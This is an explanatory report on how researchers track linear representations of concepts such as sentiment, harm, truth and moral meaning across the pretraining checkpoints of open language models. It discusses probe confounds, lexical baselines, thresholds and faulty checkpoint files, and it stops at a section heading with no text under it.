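# The order in which safety-relevant concepts become linearly represented during pretraining

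## What is a linear representation, and how is it followed through training?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Activations for cheerful and gloomy sentences differ along one direction, and activations for true and false statements differ along another. Other directions correspond to harmful requests, flattery and the model's own refusals. Safety researchers care about these directions because they can use them to detect whether a concept is active and to change what the model writes.

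A model's weights start out random, so training has to produce these directions. Some developers publish copies of their models saved at many points during training, which researchers can use to study when each direction appears and in what order. The results help determine how early a developer could monitor for a dangerous trait or act on it, and whether the concept a safeguard relies on exists by then.

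### Tokens, training and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is often split into several. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Each adjustment is called a step, and a copy of the weights saved after a step is called a checkpoint.

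Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and often reward it for answers that pass some check (reinforcement learning). Many now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, which Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) call mid-training in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. They use the term for the last 5 to 10% of the base model's training computation, which uses higher-quality text and synthetic mathematics.

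Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The vector has 512 numbers in the smallest model discussed below and 4,096 in a typical model with seven billion weights. A direction is specific to one layer of one checkpoint. Researchers also have to choose which tokens to record activations from. Some use the last token of a sentence, while others average over a whole generated answer.

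### Computing a direction by hand

Suppose an absurdly small model has a residual stream of only two numbers. Two cheerful sentences give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (−1, 0). The cheerful mean is (3, 2) and the gloomy mean is (0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives

v = (3, 2) − (0, 1) = (3, 1).

This is the difference in means, the simplest way to find a direction.

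A fifth sentence has activation (2, 1). Its score is the dot product with v, which is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The point halfway between the two means, (1.5, 1.5), scores 6, so the fifth sentence is slightly on the cheerful side.

To steer a model, a researcher adds the direction to an activation instead of using it to score the activation. Adding v to the gloomy point (1, 2) gives (4, 3), and the score rises from 5 to 15. In a real model, the researcher adds v at a chosen layer while the model generates text, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. If the direction works, the text becomes cheerful.

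How much to add is a delicate matter, since a small push does nothing and a large one wrecks the text. Comparing checkpoints makes it harder, because the typical length of an activation changes a good deal over pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore scale the push to the model they are steering:

h ← h + c · m · v / |v|

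Here h is the activation, m is the average length of activations at that layer and c is a constant. When c is 0.5, the push is half as long as the average activation at every checkpoint. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed multiplier of 40 throughout. If activations grow during training, a fixed multiplier gives a relatively weaker push at later checkpoints, which makes it harder to tell when steering starts to work.

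### Trained probes and AUROC

A linear probe also multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, but an optimiser chooses the weights to classify a set of labelled examples as well as possible. The usual method is logistic regression.

Logistic regression and the difference in means can classify the same sentence differently, even on the toy data. When a straight line separates the classes, logistic regression converges on the line with the widest margin, which is the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side (Marks and Tegmark, 2023, *The Geometry of Truth*). For the four points above, that line is x + y = 4, and the probe's direction is (1, 1), about 27 degrees away from v. The fifth sentence has x + y = 3, so the trained probe classifies it as gloomy, although the difference in means classified it as cheerful.

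Both answers are valid because the methods serve different purposes. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which activations also vary with a second feature, whose direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, which helps it classify examples but makes the direction a poorer estimate of the concept's own. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-in-means probes generalised to new datasets as well as the other probes did, and their directions had more influence on the model's output. This is a good reason to prefer the difference in means for steering. The case for it is weaker for classification alone, and Marks and Tegmark themselves add a correction for interference when the test data resemble the training data.

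A probe on a real model has thousands of weights, so it can fit a few hundred examples perfectly whatever their labels. Researchers therefore score it on examples it was not fitted to. Even those scores can be misleading early in training, because the words in the examples may be enough to predict the label.

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two unseen cheerful sentences score 7 and 4, and two gloomy ones score 5 and 1. The cheerful sentence scores higher in three of the four cheerful–gloomy pairs (all but 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC needs no cut-off between the classes, which is convenient when activations drift from checkpoint to checkpoint. However, it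 doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, so a probe that ranks every pair correctly by a tiny margin also gets 1.

### Three meanings of "the model represents X"

The phrase covers three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that X is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts X from the activations of unseen examples better than a stated baseline does. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about X, but the rest of the network may not use it.

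A stronger claim is that X is steerable, meaning that adding the direction changes the output as intended, and more than a random direction of the same length would. Decodability does not guarantee steerability. She and her colleagues found that a model can represent anger long before steering can make it express anger. Steering also has a weakness as evidence, because it shows how later layers respond to activations that may rarely or never occur on ordinary text.

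The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary text. One way to test this is to remove the direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. For example, the cheerful point (4, 1) scores 13 against v = (3, 1), and v scores 10 against itself, so we subtract 13/10 × (3, 1) = (3.9, 1.3). This leaves (0.1, −0.3), which scores zero. If a behaviour persists after the direction is removed at every layer and token, the direction was not necessary for that behaviour.

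Another way is to swap activations between two runs, which is called patching. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict. They then replaced single activations with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's preference moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Large effects came from the activations over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and full stop, and those just before the answer. This kind of patching locates the relevant activations, but it replaces whole vectors, so it cannot identify a single direction within them. Marks and Tegmark needed separate experiments for that.

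### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from findings like these. It holds that neural networks encode all or most of the concepts they have learned as directions in activation space, and that a concept is stronger the further the activation extends along its direction. Each direction normally combines many neurons.

The claim that models represent concepts linearly remains a hypothesis. Successful probes show that some of the tested concepts are linear, but they are little evidence about the rest. A few concepts seem poor candidates. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which a circle fits better than a line. A direction can also represent something much narrower than its label suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along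 one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. A truth direction found using only the first form would therefore classify the second form backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two forms shared a direction.

When a probe fails to find a concept at a training checkpoint, the model may still encode it in another form, or in fragments that have not yet merged into one direction.

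### Models with public checkpoints

To follow a direction through training, researchers repeat the measurement at successive checkpoints. They can compute a new direction at each checkpoint, which tests whether the concept is linearly represented there, or reuse one direction across checkpoints, which tests whether the direction stays the same. Both methods require intermediate checkpoints, which few developers have released. In the table, sizes are numbers of weights, and token counts exclude mid-training and later stages, except for CrystalCoder, whose count covers all three of its training phases.

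| Models | Sizes | Tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| CrystalCoder | 6.7 billion | about 1.4 trillion | 136 to 152 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion | thousands across the family |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | all intermediate checkpoints |
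| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | intermediate checkpoints |

The training data are public in every case, or the developers provide scripts that rebuild them.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is the most carefully controlled of these. Each model size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version processed the same data in the same order, and a tool reconstructs the exact contents of each batch, so a researcher can count how often a word had come up by a given checkpoint. The checkpoints are closest together early in training, when the models change fastest. There is one before training, then one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. However, the Pythia models are older and processed only about a twentieth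 as many tokens as the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, so a concept that needs more text than that will look absent.

Amber and CrystalCoder come from LLM360, an initiative for fully open models. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, split Amber's data into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after each. They report that four chunks crashed the training, so they skipped those and repeated the first four to make up the number. They did not save the optimiser's state, so it started afresh each time training resumed, and they stored early checkpoints at reduced numerical precision. The checkpoint numbers also need care because they can exceed 360. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses a published Amber checkpoint numbered 410 and places it at 1.3 trillion tokens.

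CrystalCoder's mix of training data changed partway through. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that code made up about 5% of the data for the first 345 billion tokens and 63% for the next 927 billion, before a short final phase that was mostly code. This change may therefore explain the timing of a concept that appears after the first quarter of training. The number of checkpoints is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in their text, while Liu and colleagues give 143.

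The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the checkpoints and data from every stage, including post-training, so researchers can trace a direction from the first steps to the finished assistant. Apertus, a Swiss project, is a useful contrast because Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, drew on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English. A result that holds for both OLMo 3 and Apertus is unlikely to be a quirk of one English web crawl.

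### Putting studies on one scale

Some studies report when a concept appeared in steps, some in tokens and some as a share of training. Converting between them takes one multiplication:

tokens processed = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens. Ai2's *OLMo* repository lists step 1,907,359 of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 at 4,001 billion tokens, which is also about 2.1 million per step. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 uses 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens per step, so its step 1,000 falls at about 4.2 billion tokens.

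It is safer to calculate a checkpoint's token count by multiplying its step number by the number of tokens per step than to rely on its file name. *Stage clarifications*, a forum post by Neelectric about the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, lists early checkpoints whose names put both step 600 and step 700 at 3 billion tokens. At 4.2 million tokens per step, the counts are 2.5 and 2.9 billion. The names round up, which matters a lot at the start of training but hardly at all later on.

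The choice of unit can also reverse an order. Imagine that the same concept appears at these three points:

| Model | Step | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (any size) | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 3.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 0.31% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 4,000 | 16.8 billion | 0.28% |

The order is OLMo 3, Pythia, OLMo 2 by training steps; Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 by tokens; and OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Pythia by share of training completed. Each step is one adjustment to the weights, and a model with larger batches processes more text per step, whereas tokens measure the amount of text directly. Share depends on when the developer decided to stop training, which cannot have influenced anything early in training except through a learning-rate schedule planned around the final length.

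Percentages of training are the measure most likely to mislead, because they depend on the total. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that directions for character traits form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, which is about 13 billion tokens. The same amount of text would be more than 4% of a Pythia run. The total can also be ambiguous. She and colleagues report that steering towards anger begins to work in CrystalCoder at about 68% of all training steps. This is roughly 870 billion tokens if the total leaves out the short final phase, and 930 billion if it includes it. A total can also change later. The developers of Apertus continued its pretraining to make Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, so any percentage of "Apertus training" now needs a version number.

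Tokens are the best common scale, but an imperfect one. Models split text differently, so a billion tokens is not the same amount of text for every model, and a model learns different things from a billion tokens of code than from a billion tokens of web pages. The pace of learning also differs, because developers raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from zero over a warm-up period of varying length. The warm-up lasts 2,000 steps (8.4 billion tokens) in OLMo 3 and 86 steps (less than half a billion tokens) in CrystalCoder. At 2 billion tokens, OLMo 3's learning rate is still a quarter of its peak, while CrystalCoder's is already past its peak.

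Within a single training run, steps, tokens and the share of training completed all increase together, so two concepts appear in the same order whichever measure is used. Comparisons within one run are therefore much stronger evidence about order than comparisons between papers, but few within-run comparisons exist.

Even within one run, the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a concept's onset can be dated. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the concept's measure passes a chosen threshold, but the measure could have passed it at any time since the previous checkpoint. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a rerun of the start of the 1-billion-weight model's training, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. The only checkpoints it shares with the official run are steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. With the official checkpoints alone, two concepts that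 appeared 15 billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. The rerun reduces the spacing to about 2 billion tokens, but it produced a slightly different model because training on this hardware is not exactly repeatable, even from the same initial weights.

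## How can a probe find a concept that the model has not yet learned?

A probe can pass its threshold at step 0, before the model has trained on any text. An onset is meant to mark when the model changed, and an onset at step 0 can't do that. The probe has detected some difference between the two sets of examples, but that difference may not be the concept.

### Harmful prompts at step 0

Maruyama and Pace ran into this problem in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report posted on a forum. They tracked seven categories of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, from its random initial weights to the finished assistant. For each category they took 1,000 harmful prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At every checkpoint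 they computed the difference in means at layer 15 and scored it on about 150 unseen prompts of each kind.

The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation. Read literally, this puts the onset of harm at step 0.

A probe can probably find a concept that the model has not learned because an untrained transformer's weights are random but fixed, so the word "steal" gets the same arbitrary vector every time and "poem" gets a different one. Later layers mix these vectors without erasing them. If "steal" is common in the harmful training prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the mean activation for harmful prompts shifts towards the vector for "steal". The probe learns the link between the word and harm entirely from the labels, and it gives a high score to an unseen prompt containing the word.

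To test this, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, but kept the directions computed from the original prompts. In some categories the early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Violence and privacy stayed near 1.0 even at step 0. An untrained network has not learned synonyms, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some cue. One possible source is the rewriting instructions, which called for matching the length and punctuation of the training prompts only when the prompt was harmful.

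The score started near chance only on some of the test sets from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". When harmful prompts are tested against these harmless versions, the untrained model's AUROC is about 0.5 to 0.7, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace, and it rises fairly steadily with training. When Wang and colleagues also paraphrased the harmless versions, high early scores returned because the two classes now differed in sentence structure. The same directions at the same checkpoints therefore have different onsets on different test prompts.

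The seven directions never merged into one. Their similarity to a general harm direction changed sharply over roughly the first thousand steps and then held fairly steady, with privacy furthest from the rest. Maruyama and Pace also used the directions to steer the finished assistant. The earliest directions garbled its output or failed to control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 (420 billion tokens) onwards changed its refusal rate modestly, and those from post-training changed it much more.

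### True statements on a random network

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on truth and got the opposite result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and recorded its activations on true and false statements about which class an animal belongs to. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression and a support vector machine scored an AUROC of 0.50, a small neural network 0.52 and the difference in means 0.58. With the pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0.

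The contrast probably comes from the data. "A trout is a fish" and "a dog is a mammal" are true, while "a trout is a mammal" and "a dog is a fish" are false. Each word occurs equally often in true and false statements, so no single word predicts the label, whereas harmful prompts contain many words that do. Maruyama and Pace found a similar contrast within their own training run, where the score of a truth direction for statements about cities did not start near the ceiling. They also think the dataset is a more likely cause than the concept. A chance-level score at step 0 is good evidence that the examples are free of easy cues, but it does not show that a model learns truth later than harm.

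### What each control rules out

The easiest control is to run the probe on an untrained model, which in a checkpoint study is the step-0 checkpoint. This rules out scores that random weights alone could produce, but training can also raise scores by making individual words easier to tell apart, well before the model combines them into anything more complex. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 with sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes averaged 59% accuracy at step 0, while a classifier that used only the words reached 86%. A rise in probe accuracy from 59% to 86% during training could therefore come entirely from the words becoming easier to recover from the activations.

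The 86% is the lexical floor, the accuracy a simple classifier fitted to word counts reaches on held-out examples. In Wang and colleagues' harm datasets, classifiers using counts of words and short phrases reached accuracies of 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. This is close to the accuracy of probes on finished assistants, which exceeded 98%.

Both halves of a paired example must go on the same side of the train-test split, because a classifier trained on one half can exploit the words it shares with the other. Reblitz-Richardson also counts 40% accuracy as 60%, since a classifier that is consistently wrong has found a signal too. Across that paper's four datasets, covering moral words, sentiment, moral context and syntax, the order of the onsets exactly matched the order of the lexical floors from highest to lowest, so word counts alone would have predicted it.

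A probe that beats a word-only baseline on one test set may not beat it on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harm probes in four model families. The probes clearly beat the baseline on prompts built to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

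Minimal pairs control for differences in topic, length and format, which can all separate BeaverTails from Alpaca, but they leave one cue, the swapped word itself. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which the swapped words are mild and the context decides the moral meaning. In one pair, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger or to a "wealthy" one. The floor for these pairs is 63%.

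A stricter test trains the probe on some wordings and tests it on others. The harder pairs come in four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained on three types and tested on the fourth. At the final checkpoint the probes averaged 85%, against 60% for word counts, so they had not simply memorised particular words. They could still have been responding to how pleasant the words are. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", and a trained model may well represent pleasant words similarly.

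A probe's failure to transfer can also have more than one explanation. Wang and colleagues trained probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but flagged only 0 to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar datasets. They conclude that the probes learn surface patterns. Part of the drop may instead come from the cut-off between the classes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also found that the cut-off does not carry over from one dataset to another. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a single cut-off.

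The probes also classified most of the "bread" prompts as harmful. The probes' training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so phrasing was a reliable cue for harm. The result is strong evidence that this training data was inadequate, but weaker evidence that the models lack a representation of harm.

A control task measures how much a probe can simply memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

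selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the real task, a probe does almost as well on the untrained network as on ELMo's second layer. The control shows that the probe relies more on word identity when the network is untrained. Using a linear probe reduces the risk that the probe learns the task itself but doesn't remove it, since one linear probe learned 71% of the control's arbitrary labels.

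A weakness of selectivity in checkpoint studies is that it can change during training merely because words become easier or harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the model is random, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

Some researchers use a looser version of the control task, in which they shuffle the labels of whole examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks in roughly this way. Maruyama and Pace shuffled their training labels 20 times and got a mean AUROC of 0.512 on the real test labels. This near-chance result makes a fault in the procedure less likely, but it cannot show whether the probe relies on word cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

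Individual shuffles also gave scores far from 0.5 at late checkpoints. By chance, a shuffle may put a few more harmful prompts in one group, which tilts the direction slightly towards harm or away from it. When the activations are well separated, a slight tilt is enough to rank most test prompts correctly, or most of them backwards. A single shuffle is therefore a poor control. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on benchmark questions that leaked into training data, requires both randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, and this combination would suit studies of harm too.

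Repeating the measurement with several random seeds shows how much the measured onset depends on chance. With four different splits of the harder moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson's probe passed 70% at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A gap of 2,000 steps between two concepts would therefore mean little if each had been measured on a single split. Small test sets add to the noise. Another comparison in the same paper used only 16 test examples, so each one changed the accuracy by more than six percentage points.

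These repeats vary the probe and keep the model fixed. Researchers need several training runs to find out whether an order would recur if a developer trained the model again. *PolyPythias* provides 45 new runs, nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 checkpoints in total. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned guide to the models, the repositories for the original 14- and 31-million-weight models until February 2026 held versions trained on deduplicated text. The new runs used the standard text, so published comparisons with the original seed at these two sizes partly reflect the difference in datasets.

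### Saturation and fragility

A probe that already scores near 100% cannot register further improvement. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for morally loaded words averaged about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps of the study. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six sizes of Pythia on four kinds of controlled task and found an AUROC of at least 0.990 at step 1,000, the first checkpoint tested. Such curves show that every onset came early, but not which came first.

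Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is a second measure, fragility. The probe is the same one, trained on clean activations, but the test activations now get random Gaussian noise. The critical noise is the smallest noise level that pushes accuracy below 0.6:

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy(h + ε) < 0.6, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here h is an activation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each of its numbers. A representation with a low σ* is fragile.

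Suppose every test activation lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at distance d from it. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probe still classifies an activation correctly with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls below 0.6 once σ exceeds about 3.95d. Doubling d from 1 to 2 therefore raises this critical noise level from 3.95 to 7.9, while accuracy without noise stays at 100%. Reblitz-Richardson tried only noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, later adding 30 and 100, so both cases would be recorded as 10.

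On this measure the model seemed to keep changing long after accuracy had levelled off, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the decline in mean critical noise disappeared when activations were rescaled to a common size at every layer and checkpoint. Before rescaling, mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After rescaling, it went from 13.8 to 15.0. Late layers had also come to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations are about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbs them much less. After rescaling, they tolerated only about twice as much noise as early layers, and even that difference may be an artefact of how the activations are spread.

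The flaw probably also affects comparisons between checkpoints at a fixed layer, although Reblitz-Richardson regards these as safe and treats the flaw as a problem for comparisons between layers. In the paper's own results, raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the fall, so the activations probably shrank during training. Checkpoint studies therefore need the rescaling too. The rescaled measure changes little after accuracy saturates.

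Rescaling weakened one result but did not eliminate it. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, another on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on text by Darwin. Peak accuracy was 74 or 75% in all three, but the copy trained on bare moral statements was the most fragile. Rescaling reduced the gap in fragility between that copy and the one trained on stories by about two-thirds, to 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91).

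### How a threshold can reverse the order

The order of two concepts can also depend on the accuracy at which a researcher declares them present. These learning curves are invented:

| Step | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 6,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 7,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The order of A and B reverses twice as the threshold rises, because their curves cross twice. With a threshold of 0.6, A appears at step 1,000 and B at step 3,000. With 0.7, B appears at step 3,000 and A at step 4,000. With 0.9, A appears at step 5,000 and B at step 7,000.

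Published thresholds vary. Reblitz-Richardson uses 0.6 to find the first layer that encodes a concept and 0.7 to find the first step. Two of the four probes in that study level off at about 0.77, so they would have no onset at a threshold of 0.9. The 0.7 threshold is above the lexical floor for those two probes' datasets but below it for the other two. The order in which concepts appear is more convincing if it holds at several thresholds, each above the lexical floor for its dataset.

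### Labels, spacing and corrupted checkpoints

The number of labelled examples also affects a concept's measured onset. With enough examples, a probe can memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained network almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech labelling. When Zhang and Bowman cut the number of training examples, the trained networks did clearly better. A concept probed with 10,000 labels may therefore appear earlier than one probed with 200, even if the model learns both at the same time.

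Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a temporary reversal as well as make an onset date less precise. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 retrained a small Pythia model and saved it every 50 steps through a period when it scores below chance on a grammatical task. The score was lowest at step 2,850, and the official checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, are too sparse to resolve the dip. Maruyama and Pace also saw sharp jumps in probe scores on the reworded prompts, around steps 80,000 and 200,000. If a score passes the threshold and then falls back, the first crossing is a poor estimate of the onset, so it is safer to require several consecutive checkpoints above the threshold.

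Finally, the checkpoints may contain the wrong weights. Before running any probes, Xun computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each set of weights and found that differently labelled checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia were identical. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared five generations of these files. In the current version of the model trained on the standard Pile, the single-file weights are the same at every step and almost match the deduplicated model's final weights. The weights split across several files in the same repository are copies of the deduplicated model's weights at the corresponding step.

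A researcher who loads the single files would find every learned concept fully formed at "step 0", while the split files would give a believable learning curve for the wrong model. Li's retraining experiments also suggest, but do not prove, that the deduplicated model was trained on the standard Pile. If so, any count of how often a word appeared in its training data would be unreliable.

EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia, is repairing the files. Researchers can find repeated checkpoints by hashing them, and can find a trained model labelled as untrained by measuring its loss. A real step 0 checkpoint should have a loss close to ln 50,000, or about 10.8, which is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

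## Do sentiment and moral meaning appear in a fixed order?

In the training run with the clearest comparison, probes detect morally loaded words first, then sentiment, and, several billion tokens later, moral meaning that depends on context. Context-dependent moral meaning still lags behind moral words under a stricter test. Where sentiment falls in the order depends mostly on which test sentences researchers use.

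### Sentiment as a neuron and as a direction

Researchers found sentiment inside language models well before they could track its development during training. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in sequence and keeps a running summary of it. The network learned to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. It received no sentiment labels, but one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at +1 or −1 made the network write positive or negative text, a method that *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) applied to fake reviews. This result is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining because the researchers deliberately chose training text full of opinions.

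In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They could compute it from thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives, and five different methods gave similar directions. Removing the direction from a model classifying film reviews cut the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%.

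Tigges and colleagues also looked at negation. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" has a negative score after the first layer of GPT-2 and a positive one by the tenth. Across 27 negated examples, 78 to 100% of the scores changed sign, depending on how they had computed the direction. The score therefore reflects the word itself in early layers and its meaning within the phrase in later ones. A sentiment probe may need only the word-level score to pass its threshold.

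A single direction may also be too simple to describe how models represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from a remainder that varies with how a text uses the sentiment. Both of these transformer studies examine finished models, so they cannot show when the direction appears during pretraining.

### Four probes on one training run

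Reblitz-Richardson compared the onset of sentiment with that of three other concepts, using 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each of the model's 16 layers has its own probe, which uses the average activation over all the tokens in a sentence. Onset is the first checkpoint at which the probes' mean accuracy across layers reaches 70%.

| Probe | Example pair | Onset (step) | Tokens | Accuracy at onset | Lexical floor | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
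|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed the woman" / "greeted the woman" | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 79% | 80% | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | a judge takes a gift to free an "innocent" / "guilty" prisoner | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 71% | 63% | 77% |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 72% | 59% | 77% |

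The higher the lexical floor, the earlier the onset. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match this way one time in 24, so the match could be luck. But there is more direct evidence against the first two onsets. The moral-word probe scores ten points below its floor at step 1,000, and the sentiment probe scores one point below its floor at step 2,000, so counting words would have done better in both cases. These onsets mark when certain words become easy to recover from the activations.

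The gaps between consecutive onsets are also small. Moral words and sentiment are one checkpoint apart, and each curve comes from a single split of the data. For moral meaning in context, the onset is at step 7,000, after syntax, in two of the four splits.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two curves as step-like and the other two as gradual, and suggests that a model can learn a single word's associations suddenly but has to learn combinations of words bit by bit. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the moral-word probe took four checkpoints rather than one to reach 94% (at step 4,000).

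The ceiling for context and syntax may be lower because a model with one billion weights encodes these distinctions poorly, or because the probing method loses them. Averaging activations over tokens discards the tokens' order, and the two halves of the syntax example contain the same words. The probe can therefore tell them apart only if the misplaced word has changed the activations of individual tokens. Running the same probes on larger models would help decide between these explanations.

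### When moral context becomes readable

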